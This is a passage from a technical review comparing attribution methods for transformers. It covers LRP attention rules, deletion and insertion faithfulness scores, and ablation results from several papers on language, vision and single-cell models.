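A random ranking has an expected difference of zero between the two areas, because a random order read backwards is another random order. In a purely additive model, the LeRF curve adds no information. The features MoRF has removed after $k$ steps are the ones that remain under LeRF after $n-k$ steps, so the outputs at these two points add up to 4 in the worked case, and so do the two areas. In real models, the two curves can rank methods differently. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping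 and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, trace this to how quickly random removals destroy the output. If a random order ruins the prediction within a few steps, a good ranking can improve on it only slightly under MoRF but by much more under LeRF. Subtracting one area from the other cancels this random baseline.

Summarizing a curve by its area can also hide its shape. In an image experiment from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), integrated gradients produced by far the fastest initial drop, but its curve then leveled off.

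### Adding tokens back

Some tests start from an empty input and restore the tokens one at a time. In the worked example, restoring $a$, $b$ and $c$ in that order gives 0, 3, 5, 4, which is the LeRF curve read backwards. Restoring them in the reverse order gives 0, −1, 1, 4, which is the MoRF curve read backwards. Achtibat and colleagues therefore treat the areas from insertion and deletion as identical, and *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) makes the same observation about its tests on text.

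The areas under the deletion and insertion curves match only if both tests replace missing tokens in the same way and run to the end. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7 percent of each image. Their curves therefore cover only slightly damaged images, whereas the first 100 steps of an insertion test would cover nearly empty ones.

Ali and colleagues use one score of each type. To compute the area under the activation curve, they start with a sentence of only "UNK" tokens, the placeholder for unknown words. They then restore the original tokens from most to least relevant and record the probability of the correct class. A larger area is better. Apart from the choice of output, this score is the same as the LeRF area.

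For their second score, which measures pruning, they remove tokens from the smallest absolute relevance to the largest and record the squared change in the logits, so a lower area is better. In the worked case, pruning gives outputs of 4, 5, 3 and 0. The squared changes are 0, 1, 1 and 16, with a mean of 4.5. Removing $c$ raises the output from 4 to 5, which improves the ranking's LeRF area but worsens its squared error.

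Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, report two scores, disruption and recovery. For disruption they set the embeddings of the top $K$ tokens to zero, and for recovery they set all the others to zero. Both times they record the probability of the correct next token as $K$ varies. The disruption score is the probability that remains, so lower is better. Recovery minus disruption would be an area between curves if $K$ covered the whole range evenly. But a random ranking totals 8.56 on their factual prompts, so their totals don't seem to have the same zero point as that area.

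Jantsch and colleagues compare these scores to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that highlight the text supporting their answers. If $r$ is the highlighted text and $m(x)_j$ the probability of the predicted class, comprehensiveness is

$$m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j ,$$

the drop after removing $r$. Sufficiency concerns the opposite case, in which only $r$ remains. Each measure looks at one fixed selection of text, so it corresponds to a single point on a curve. DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question and do not claim that their metrics are the best ones.

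### Scores that use the size of an attribution

Leave-one-out (LOO) removes a single token from the intact input and then puts it back before removing the next:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

You et al. compute the Pearson correlation between a rule's attributions and the LOO values for the same input, then average it over the dataset. Halving every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged, but the correlation depends on the attributions' relative sizes, whereas a deletion curve depends only on their order.

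The two kinds of score can therefore rank attributions differently, even in the worked case, where LOO is 3, 2 and −1. Attributions of 30, 2 and −1 have the right order and reach the maximum area of 2, but their correlation with LOO is only 0.75. Attributions of 2, 3 and −1 put the first two in the wrong order, which lowers the area to 1.5, but their correlation is higher, at 0.88.

Related tests remove several tokens at once. Blücher and colleagues describe them as removing a fixed number of features and comparing the sum of their attributions with the drop in the output. Faithfulness Correlation, which Bhatt and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this for randomly drawn sets and reports the correlation between the sums and the drops. When each set contains one token, this is the correlation between the attributions and the LOO scores.

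### The choices behind a score

A transformer needs a vector at every position, so the designer of a deletion test has to define what "removing" a token means. The removal operator may set the token's embedding to zero, replace the token with a placeholder, or hide the position from attention. For images, Blücher and colleagues compare options ranging from filling a region with the average color to using a generative model to produce a plausible replacement.

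The operator can even change the sign of an effect. In the two-token example, setting token 2 to zero changes its value from 2 to 0 and leaves its key at 0. The token keeps its attention weight of 0.25, and the output falls from 3.5 to 3. Hiding token 2 from attention instead moves all the weight to token 1 and raises the output to 4, so no single attribution can match both results.

The test must also record either a logit or a probability. A probability depends on the logits of the competing answers as well, so it stays the same if every logit falls by 2. Jantsch and colleagues attribute the logit but measure the probability. They acknowledge that their method misses mechanisms that help the right answer by suppressing its competitors.

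Rankings may use signed or absolute relevance scores. A token with a strongly negative score comes last in a signed ranking but near the top in an absolute one. In a signed ranking, neither kind of rollout can place tokens that oppose the prediction below irrelevant ones.

Finally, tests differ in the size of the pieces they remove. For language models, Achtibat and colleagues add up the relevance within each embedding and remove whole tokens, but for image models they remove single pixels. Samek and colleagues remove patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Blücher and colleagues average pixel attributions over larger regions, using 25 to 5,000 per image. Some tests also remove pieces from only part of the input. When Jantsch and colleagues test question answering, they remove tokens only from the supporting paragraph.

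| Score | Used by | Removal operator | Recorded output | Order | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | Samek and colleagues | Random pixel values | Class score | Signed | Higher |
| Area between curves | Achtibat and colleagues | Zero embedding or pixel | Logit | Signed | Higher |
| Area under activation curve | Ali and colleagues | "UNK" token | Class probability | Signed | Higher |
| Area under squared error | Ali and colleagues | "UNK" token | Squared change in logits | Absolute | Lower |
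| Disruption and recovery | Jantsch and colleagues | Zero embedding | Next-token probability | Top $K$ | Lower disruption, higher recovery |
| Correlation with LOO | You and colleagues | Attention mask | Logit | None | Higher |

These choices can change how attribution methods rank. Across 40 setups, Blücher and colleagues obtained 17 different MoRF rankings of the same methods and 23 different LeRF rankings.

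### Removing one token or many

In an additive model, deleting a token has the same effect whether it is deleted first or last. But language is often redundant, and then the order can matter. Suppose a film review contains the words "superb", "excellent" and "fun". A classifier adds 4 to its score if the review contains "superb", "excellent" or both, and adds 1 if it contains "fun", so the intact review scores 5.

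Removing either "superb" or "excellent" alone changes nothing, because the other is still there. The LOO values are therefore 0, 0 and 1, which makes "fun" the most important word. But a ranking with "fun" first scores worse than random in a deletion test. Its MoRF curve is 5, 4, 4, 0 and its LeRF curve is 5, 5, 1, 0, so the difference is −0.5. Putting the two strong words first gives +0.5. A ranking can therefore fail the cumulative test even when it correctly reflects the effect of removing each word alone.

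Adding a single word to an empty review produces a third set of scores: 4 for "superb", 4 for "excellent" and 1 for "fun". Blücher and colleagues point out that removing one feature from the full input and adding one to the empty input are the two extreme cases in the average that defines the Shapley value. In this example, the Shapley values are 2, 2 and 1.

Faithfulness Correlation can rank LOO and Shapley values in opposite orders on the same example, depending on how many words are deleted at once. With sets of one word, the correlation with the drops in the output is 1 for the LOO values and −1 for the Shapley values. With sets of two words, deleting the two strong words lowers the output by 4, and deleting either pair that includes "fun" lowers it by 1. The correlation is then −1 for the LOO values and 1 for the Shapley values.

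Something similar seems to happen in trained models. You et al. ranked tokens by LOO and ran the cumulative test on BERT, an older language model, which they had trained to classify film reviews. On IMDB, a dataset of long reviews, LOO had an area between curves of 3.14, while the value-only and full-softmax rules both scored above 6. On SST, a dataset of short sentences, LOO scored 0.78 and the two rules scored 0.79 and 0.83. You et al. suspect that features are more correlated in IMDB's longer texts, which could explain why the gap is much larger there.

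The choice of output can also create redundancy. Suppose two words each add 4 to the gap between the logits of two classes, and the gap is zero without them. Their effects on the logit gap add up, but the predicted probability is 0.9997 with both words, 0.98 with either one removed, and 0.5 with both removed. Measured by probability, each word looks almost irrelevant when it is removed alone.

Tokens can also matter only in combination. In You and colleagues' example, $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, the LOO values add up to 72. A cumulative test on this product gives every ranking the same curve, 24, 0, 0, 0, so it cannot distinguish good rankings from bad ones.

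The letter to Ben combines this kind of interaction with irrelevant words. In a simplified version, the score for "Lima" is 1 if both "Lima" and the second "Ben" are present and 0 otherwise. The word "so" has no effect. One attribution ranks the words "Lima", "Ben", "so". Another gives "Ben" too little credit and ranks them "Lima", "so", "Ben". Their MoRF areas are both 0.25, because both remove "Lima" first, which drops the output to 0. Their LeRF areas are 0.5 and 0.25, because the second ranking removes "Ben" first. Here, the credit a rule sends along the query-key path improves only the LeRF half of the score.

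## Does holding attention weights fixed improve on the plain gradient?

The evidence that the value-only rule beats the plain gradient starts with Ali and colleagues, whose method holds both the attention weights and LayerNorm's standard deviation constant. Later papers often adopt both changes together, so when "LRP" outscores the gradient, either change could be responsible. Ali and colleagues also scored each change on its own, so their effects can be separated.

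### Two changes on nine datasets

Seven of the nine datasets contain text. IMDB and SST-2 are film reviews, three others are tweets labeled for sentiment, emotion or hate speech, and two are lines of dialogue labeled for sentiment or emotion. The text classifiers start from BERT's word embeddings and reach 88.1 percent accuracy on IMDB and 81.3 percent on SST-2. The other two datasets contain graphs. MNIST contains handwritten digits cut into patches, and BACE contains 1,522 molecules labeled by whether they block a particular enzyme. The model for both is a two-layer Graphormer, a transformer adapted to graphs.

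The activation test restores the most relevant words first, and the pruning test replaces the least relevant words with "UNK" first. On graphs, both tests use nodes instead of words. The table gives the scores for the two film datasets and the average activation score across all nine datasets.

| Method | SST-2 activation (higher is better) | SST-2 pruning (lower is better) | IMDB activation | IMDB pruning | Mean activation |
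|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 3.97 | 0.673 | 2.16 | 0.535 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 2.43 | 0.738 | 1.04 | 0.569 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.821 | 2.26 | 0.872 | 1.63 | 0.658 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.920 | 0.87 | 0.728 |
| Attention weights fixed | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.911 | 0.77 | 0.737 |
| LayerNorm fixed | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.935 | 0.69 | 0.777 |
| Both fixed | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.939 | 0.65 | 0.783 |

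Most of the gain over the plain gradient comes from fixing LayerNorm. On SST-2, fixing only the attention weights raises the activation score by 0.008, while fixing only LayerNorm raises it by 0.060. On IMDB, fixing only the attention weights slightly worsens the score. Over all nine datasets, the two changes together add 0.055 on average. The attention change contributes 0.009 of this if applied first and 0.006 if applied after the LayerNorm change, or 11 to 16 percent of the total.

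Fixing the attention weights matters somewhat more in the pruning test, at least on SST-2, where fixing them after LayerNorm accounts for 0.22 of the total improvement of 0.54. On the other eight datasets, the share from fixing them ranges from 8 to 22 percent.

The results are also more consistent when LayerNorm is fixed. On its own, the attention change improves the activation score on six datasets, lowers it on IMDB and BACE, and leaves it unchanged on MNIST. It makes pruning worse on three datasets. But once LayerNorm is fixed, it improves both scores on all nine datasets. Some of these improvements are as small as 0.001, and the tables have no error bars. Still, if the change had no effect, a score would move in the same direction on all nine datasets only about once in 256 tries. The effect on these models therefore seems real but small.

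The vector (3, 1) illustrates why LayerNorm matters so much. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so it normalizes to (1, −1). Suppose the output to explain is the first normalized component. Any two-component vector whose first component is larger also normalizes to (1, −1), so small changes to the input don't change the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient times input gives both components an attribution of zero even though the output is 1. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, the output becomes $(x_1 - x_2)/2$, and the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1.

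In longer vectors the gradient isn't zero, but the attributions within each vector still cancel. Because LayerNorm handles each token separately, this cancellation can remove most of a token's credit along any route through LayerNorm. The plain gradient's error in attention is smaller. In the two-token example, it added 0.82 units to the 3.5 that the values had correctly received. This may also explain why the attention change helps more reliably after the LayerNorm change, since a small correction is hard to see while a larger error remains.

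### The same swap in an image model

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tests this more directly, because it changes the attention rule while keeping LayerNorm's statistics fixed. The paper describes the backward pass as a game in which two players route credit through the network, and derives from this game a family of LRP rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately. By default, these rules send credit only through the values. An ablation instead uses the ordinary gradient through the whole attention block.

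The model is ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies photographs, and the test set has 565 images, each with a mask marking the object's pixels. The ablation covers three configurations of the method: untuned, tuned for localization, and tuned for faithfulness. Tuning used 50 separate images.

Three of the metrics measure localization. They record what share of the absolute attribution falls inside the mask, whether the highest-scoring pixel does, and how many of the top 1,000 pixels do. The other three are deletion scores based on the class logit, and lower is better for each. Two are areas under the MoRF curve, cut off after 5 or 20 percent of the steps, with the average color replacing the removed pixels. The third, selectivity, removes patches of 39 by 39 pixels.

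The ordinary gradient did worse than the value-only rule on every deletion score in every configuration, and four of these nine differences were statistically significant. In the configuration tuned for localization, the ordinary gradient also placed a smaller share of attribution inside the mask (0.624, compared with 0.711 for the value-only rule).

Part of that drop comes from losing another setting in the tuned configurations. Before credit passes through the values, this setting lowers the attention scores of tokens whose keys are sensitive to noise. It has no effect under the ordinary gradient, so the swap turns it off too. The paper separately reports results for the value-only rule without this setting, and the table below adds them.

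| Tuned for | Attention rule | Share inside mask | Top 1,000 pixels inside mask | Deletion, first 20 percent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | Ordinary gradient | 0.624 | 0.672 | 7.50 | 5.364 |
| Localization | Value-only, noise setting off | 0.671 | 0.758 | 7.38 | 5.076 |
| Localization | Value-only, noise setting on | 0.711 | 0.788 | 7.48 | 5.109 |
| Faithfulness | Ordinary gradient | 0.543 | 0.706 | 6.87 | 4.816 |
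| Faithfulness | Value-only, noise setting off | 0.546 | 0.706 | 6.87 | 4.804 |
| Faithfulness | Value-only, noise setting on | 0.549 | 0.741 | 6.78 | 4.808 |

In the configuration tuned for localization, the attention rule accounts for a little over half of the drop from 0.711 to 0.624. It also accounts for all of the loss in the deletion scores, which are slightly better with the noise setting off. In the configuration tuned for faithfulness, the two attention rules perform almost the same with the noise setting off, so the significant loss there, from 6.78 to 6.87, seems to come from the noise setting and not from the gradient through the softmax.

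The untuned configuration doesn't use the noise setting, so that setting can't confound its comparison. Two of the four significant losses in deletion scores occur in this configuration. The localization gap is small, however, with 69.4 percent of the top 1,000 pixels falling inside the mask under the ordinary gradient and 69.9 percent under the value-only rule.

The size of the benefit thus depends on the rest of the method. It is largest in the configuration tuned for localization, which concentrates credit heavily on the biggest contributions at each step. The localization scores are also weak evidence of faithfulness, since a classifier may rely on the background. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges this and notes that sharper routing can remove evidence that the network used but that lies outside the mask.

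### Why this doesn't rule out the full-softmax rule

These experiments compare the value-only rule with the plain gradient. They don't show that an attribution method should ignore queries and keys, because the full-softmax rule, which halves credit at every product, gives them less credit than the plain gradient does without ignoring them. In the two-token example, for every unit of credit given to the values, the query and keys get about 0.23 units under the plain gradient and about 0.12 under the full-softmax rule.

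In the same image tests, AttnLRP had better pixel-deletion scores than any version of the game-based method. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax either, since AttnLRP also uses a different rule in the linear layers. But it makes the ablation hard to interpret as evidence against following the query-key path in general.

### What other ablations add

Two papers from 2025 test related changes, but neither compares fixed attention weights with the plain gradient with everything else unchanged. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) improves attribution patching, a method for finding which components inside a language model matter, by using LRP in place of the plain gradient. The standard method, activation patching, replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different prompt and records how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change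 with less computation by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient.

They compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The other prompt in each pair swaps the names. RelP holds LayerNorm fixed and treats the non-linear factor in each activation function as a constant. In models with gated layers, it also halves the credit at the gates. But it has no special rule for attention, so the gradient passes through the softmax as usual.

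Averaged over eight models, the estimates' correlation with activation patching still rose from 0.48 to 0.93 for feed-forward outputs, from 0.61 to 0.84 for the residual stream, and from 0.82 to 0.91 for attention outputs. The largest gain was in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation for feed-forward outputs rose from 0.006 to 0.956. GPT-2 has no gated layers, so this gain came entirely from the changes to LayerNorm and the activation functions.

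This fits the finding that most of the plain gradient's problems lie outside attention, but it leaves open whether holding the attention weights fixed would have helped further. Jafari and colleagues suggest that analyzing gradients in attention more closely and choosing rules more carefully could improve the results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version of RelP that does freeze the attention weights, but the paper does not test whether freezing them helps.

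Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, take the opposite approach to attention. They object that fixing the attention weights may discard crucial information, and their method, GIM, keeps the gradient through the softmax but modifies it. It combines three changes:

- It fixes LayerNorm, as Ali and colleagues do.
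- It halves the gradient at the product of attention weights and values, at the product of queries and keys, and at feed-forward gates, as the full-softmax rule does.
- It computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more even.

The higher temperature addresses a problem that Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two tokens with the same value. Lowering one token's score moves weight to the other, and the output stays the same. The gradient for each score is therefore zero, even though lowering both scores would change the output. Edin and colleagues found between 65 and 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

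Self-repair could help explain why fixing the attention weights has such a small effect. Where several tokens carry similar values, or one token has nearly all the weight, the gradient through the queries and keys is already close to zero. Blocking that path therefore removes very little, so in both kinds of head the plain gradient and the value-only rule give almost the same attributions.

To see which changes matter, Edin and colleagues removed each one from GIM in turn. They tested five language models on six text datasets, covering question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. Their comprehensiveness score is the average relative drop in the output as the tokens disappear, most relevant first, so higher is better. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, it changes as follows:

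| Version of GIM | Mean comprehensiveness |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.67 |
| Without the higher softmax temperature | 0.66 |
| Without fixing LayerNorm | 0.55 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 |

The LayerNorm change matters here too, though not in every model. Removing it for the larger Qwen model left this score the same or raised it on all six datasets. The halving, which corrects the gradient's double counting at products, matters even more.

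Fixing the attention weights removes the double counting in attention by cutting off the query-key path, while halving reduces it and keeps the path open. In the earlier ablations, fixing the weights may therefore have helped by correcting the amount of credit, not by ignoring queries and keys. GIM's ablation doesn't isolate the effect of halving in attention because it also removes the halving at the feed-forward gates.

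## Does sending credit through the softmax raise deletion scores?

Achtibat and colleagues introduced the full-softmax rule and supported it with deletion tests. In their text experiments, LLaMA 2-7B predicts the next word after the first 512 tokens of a Wikipedia article and, in a separate task, classifies IMDB reviews. For the reviews, they froze the model and trained one extra linear layer on top, which reached 93 percent accuracy. Each task uses 4,000 randomly chosen texts, the same ones for every method. The test removes a token by setting its embedding to zero, and the score is the area between curves, measured in logits.

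| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Value-only | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Full-softmax | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The full-softmax method beats the value-only method by 45 percent on IMDB and 39 percent on Wikipedia. The standard errors are at most 0.13, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But gradient times input also sends credit through the softmax and does little better than a random order, so following the query-key path is not enough for a good score. It may not be necessary either, since gradient-weighted rollout hardly uses that path and scored 9.79 on Wikipedia.

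### How much of the gain comes from attention

The two LRP methods differ in attention and in LLaMA 2's gated feed-forward layers, where only the full-softmax method halves the relevance. Ali and colleagues had not covered gated layers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended Ali's reasoning to get a rule for the value-only baseline. To test the two differences separately, they started from that baseline and changed one kind of layer at a time.

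| Attention rule | Rule for gated layers | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-only | All credit to one factor | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Full-softmax | All credit to one factor | 2.09 | 9.49 |
| Full-softmax | Half to each factor | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On IMDB, the attention rule accounts for 0.37 of the total gain of 0.78, or 47 percent. On Wikipedia it accounts for 1.64 of 3.08, or 53 percent. The rest comes from the gated layers. These shares are calculated by changing the attention rule first. The ablation doesn't test the fourth combination, in which only the gated layers change, so it can't show whether the order matters.

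Even the 47 and 53 percent may not all come from the query-key path. The full-softmax rule also halves the credit that passes through the values, which can reorder the tokens on its own. A value-only rule that kept half the credit and discarded the other half would isolate the effect of halving, but the ablation doesn't include one. This possibility is serious because halving was the most important change in the ablation by Edin and colleagues.

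When LLaMA 2 answered the paper's question about Mount Everest, for example, the value-only rule put a lot of relevance on the marker that opens the text and some on apparently irrelevant words such as "Context" and "attracts". The full-softmax rule gave those words no relevance or negative relevance. In a long text, many small errors of this kind would lower the area between curves more than one misplaced token would. But calling the words irrelevant is a human judgment, and only the deletion scores test whether the model ignored them.

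### The linear layers matter more in image models

Achtibat and colleagues ran the same kind of test on three vision transformers, using 3,200 random photographs from ImageNet and setting pixels to zero. ViT-B/16 is the smallest, ViT-L/16 is a larger version, and ViT-L/32 is as deep as ViT-L/16 but cuts the image into coarser patches. The table lists the value-only rule twice, once with the epsilon rule in the linear layers and once with the gamma rule.

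| Attention rule | Rule for linear layers | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-only | Epsilon | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| Value-only | Gamma | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| Full-softmax | Gamma | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

On ViT-B/16, the gamma rule adds 3.53 to the score and the softmax path then adds 0.13, about 4 percent of the combined gain. The softmax path contributes 9 percent of the gain on ViT-L/16 and 4 percent on ViT-L/32. The 0.07 it adds on ViT-L/32 could be noise, since each of the two scores has a standard error of 0.04.

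In the best configuration, the layers that produce the queries, keys and values and the layer that combines the outputs of the heads use the epsilon rule instead of the gamma rule. The gain of 3.53 thus comes from layers outside attention, although the settings were chosen using the deletion test itself. Achtibat and colleagues do not report results for the full-softmax rule with the epsilon rule on image models. They say the softmax adds noise to the gradients in these models, so the softmax path might help less, or even hurt, without the gamma rule.

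*Playing the Network Backward* found that the gradient through the softmax made deletion scores on ViT-B/16 slightly worse. Both effects are small, and they are compatible because the paper's ablation used the plain gradient, which gives the query and keys about twice as much credit relative to the values.

A higher deletion score also doesn't mean that the attributions sum more closely to the logit, because a deletion test depends only on their order. In *HiLRP* (2026), a paper about explaining vision transformers, the full-softmax rule retained only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for the value-only rule. The full-softmax rule still produced maps that located objects better on ViT-B. The paper calls the result a "contrast-enhanced heuristic" and keeps the value-only rule as its default because the goal is to decompose the logit.

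### Repairing wrong answers and classifying cells

Two papers from 2026 compare the rules on newer models and other kinds of input. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why language models fail on standard benchmarks. For each failure, they located the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led toward a correct answer. They then attributed the difference between the two logits to the input tokens. In one case, a model was asked to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style without commas, but used one. The gradient pointed mostly to words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both LRP rules pointed to "not allowed" and "commas".

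They compared the methods on 60 failures from benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics, programming and AI agents, masking the highest-ranked tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took 1.7 tokens on average with the full-softmax rule, 2.0 with the value-only rule and 3.7 with the gradient. Both LRP rules succeeded in all 60 cases, and the gradient succeeded in 58. Attribution was about equally concentrated under the two LRP rules, with the ten highest-ranked content tokens holding 52 percent of the total under the full-softmax rule and 51 percent under the value-only rule.

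Tan and colleagues call the difference between the LRP rules marginal and consistent with a small gap in the original AttnLRP paper. That gap was small for image models but large for LLaMA 2. The type of test may explain part of the discrepancy. Masking stops after a token or two, so it checks only the top of the ranking, while the area between curves covers the whole ranking in both directions. In the letter to Ben, extra credit for "Ben" improved only the LeRF curve, which the masking test doesn't measure. The masking test also counts a case as repaired when the model switches to a different wrong token.

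*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) tested both rules on three models that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Two are adapted language models, Pythia-410M and Gemma2-2B, which read each cell as a list of gene names, starting with the most active gene. The third, scGPT, is a transformer designed for cell data. The scores come from removing genes in MoRF and LeRF order, and higher is better.

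| Attention rule | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-only | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| Full-softmax | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |

The full-softmax rule scores higher than the other LRP rule on two models and lower on the third. On all three, the two LRP rules' scores are much closer to each other than to the gradient's. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used LRP on a second task, predicting how a cell responds when one of its genes is altered, and report that those attributions were robust to the choice of LRP rule. The choice between the two attention rules therefore seems to matter little for these models.

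### Moving credit from one path to another

In all of these comparisons, the softmax path is either on or off. Jantsch and colleagues built a method with adjustable weights for the query, key and value paths, and measured the effect of changing them.

Their method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), starts with the vector whose dot product with the model's final hidden vector is the answer's logit. LTP passes this vector back through the layers and updates it at each one. This gives every position an "effective target", whose dot product with the hidden vector there estimates how much that hidden vector contributes to the logit. A token's attribution is the dot product of its embedding with the effective target at the bottom of the model. Attention heads and neurons are scored the same way, using what they add to the residual stream. One backward pass computes all of these scores.

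At an attention head, the method adds up three contributions to the target $t$:

$$g_{\text{head}}(t) = \mu_Q\, g_Q(t) + \mu_K\, g_K(t) + \mu_V\, g_V(t), \qquad \mu_Q + \mu_K + \mu_V = 1 .$$

The value term $g_V$ holds the attention weights fixed. The other two terms use the derivative of the softmax, as the full-softmax rule does. Gated layers have two weights of their own, $\mu_{\text{gate}}$ for the factor that passes through the non-linear function and $\mu_{\text{up}}$ for the other factor. These weights also add up to one.

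In the two-token example, the values would get 3.5 units of credit at full weight, and the query and keys would get 0.41 each. The default weights, one half for the values and one quarter each for the query and keys, reduce these to 1.75, 0.10 and 0.10, the same amounts the full-softmax rule assigns. LTP also divides credit evenly in gated layers by default and treats the normalization as constant, so its default setting is equivalent to the full-softmax method. Setting $\mu_V$ and $\mu_{\text{up}}$ to one gives the value-only baseline.

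The paper's main comparison includes neither LRP rule, but its sensitivity study covers both settings and several in between. One part of the study uses Llama-3.1-8B and 1,000 IMDB reviews of 200 to 500 characters. The score is recovery minus disruption, so higher is better. The table's first column gives the weight on the values, and the queries and keys share the remainder equally. The second column shows scores when only the weights in attention change, and the third shows scores when the weights in the gated layers change with them, so that $\mu_{\text{up}}$ always equals $\mu_V$.

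| Weight on the values | Attention only | Attention and gated layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.78 | 6.54 |
| 0.2 | 26.74 | 24.80 |
| 0.4 | 36.91 | 36.78 |
| 0.5 | 38.26 | 38.26 |
| 0.6 | 38.31 | 37.64 |
| 0.9 | 32.21 | 27.72 |
| 1.0 | 28.37 | 27.44 |

The best scores come from splitting the credit roughly evenly between the values and the query-key path. Attribution still works fairly well when all the credit goes to the values, but it loses most of its accuracy when none does. The query-key path seems to supplement the value path but can't replace it. When only the attention weights change, moving just a tenth of the credit from the values to the query and keys raises the score from 28.37 to 32.21.

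Another part of the study keeps the values' weight at one half and changes only how the other half is split between the query and keys. The score is 35.74 when the keys get all of that other half, 38.26 with an even split, and 39.68 when the query gets it all. Halving the credit through the values can't explain these differences, because that credit is the same each time, so credit along the query-key path must itself affect the ranking. But the study has no run in which the values keep half the credit and the query and keys get none, so it can't show how much of the ten-point gain over value-only attention comes from that path.

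### Attention and the gated layers work together

The sensitivity study also includes the combination missing from the LLaMA 2 ablation. The table below lists the four relevant settings from Jantsch and colleagues. "Split" means the default weights, which divide credit evenly. The last column covers rankings of attention heads and neurons instead of input tokens, on prompts such as "John gave a book to".

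| Attention | Gated layers | Tokens in IMDB reviews | Heads and neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-only | All credit to one factor | 27.44 | 30.04 |
| Split | All credit to one factor | 26.15 | 45.04 |
| Value-only | Split | 28.37 | 29.14 |
| Split | Split | 38.26 | 87.74 |

On the reviews, splitting the credit only in attention lowers the score by 1.29, and splitting it only in the gated layers raises it by 0.93, but making both changes raises it by 10.82. Attention would therefore account for −12 percent of the gain if it changed first and 91 percent if it changed second. The roughly equal shares on LLaMA 2 could depend just as much on the order of the changes.

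This may be because credit is divided between the attention and gated layers. If only attention halves the credit, routes through the feed-forward blocks gain weight relative to routes through attention. Halving only in the gated layers has the opposite effect. In either case, the imbalance could cancel most of the benefit of the change.

These numbers come from a single run. In the paper's main comparison, the same model with the same default setting scored only 30.17 on IMDB, eight points lower. Given that gap, the differences of about one point are meaningless, and the size of the largest difference is in some doubt.

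The effect is much larger for heads and neurons, where splitting the credit in both places nearly triples the score. This makes sense because some heads contribute mainly by influencing where later heads attend, and the value-only rule gives them no credit for that. An input token is less likely to receive no credit at all, since it usually has some route through the values too.

The gated layers matter at least as much as attention here. With attention at its default, putting 90 percent of the credit in the gated layers on the non-linear factor raises the score from 87.74 to 153.37. (Scores can exceed 100 because restoring only the helpful components can make the right answer more likely than in the intact model.) A third test, on factual prompts, shows the same difference between tokens and components. When the weights in attention and the gated layers are varied together, token attributions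 are best with 50 to 70 percent of the credit on the values and the linear factor, while head and neuron attributions are best with about 20 percent.

### Task, architecture or the other rules?

The scores above are in different units, so the relative gain from replacing the value-only attention rule with the full-softmax rule is easier to compare. The table covers only rankings of input features, with all other rules held constant.

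| Model | Input | Gated layers | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Photographs | No | +2% |
| ViT-L/16 | Photographs | No | +3% |
| ViT-L/32 | Photographs | No | +1% |
| scGPT | Gene activity | No | +4% |
| Pythia-410M | Gene names | No | +7% |
| Gemma2-2B | Gene names | Yes | −13% |
| LLaMA 2-7B | IMDB | Yes | +22% |
| LLaMA 2-7B | Wikipedia | Yes | +21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all credit to one factor in gated layers | IMDB | Yes | −5% |
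| Llama-3.1-8B, credit split in gated layers | IMDB | Yes | +35% |

This variation seems to depend on whether the attribution ranks tokens or internal components. The task explains little of it. LLaMA 2 gains about the same from the attention rule whether it classifies a review or continues an encyclopedia article. Pythia and Gemma 2 both identify cells from lists of gene names, but one gains from the rule and the other loses.

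Achtibat and colleagues favor an architectural explanation, in which their method's advantage grows with the number of non-linear operations in the model. Their question-answering results fit this pattern, since the models without gated layers all show small gains, between 1 and 7 percent. But Gemma 2 has gated layers and does worse with the full-softmax rule, so gated layers don't guarantee a benefit.

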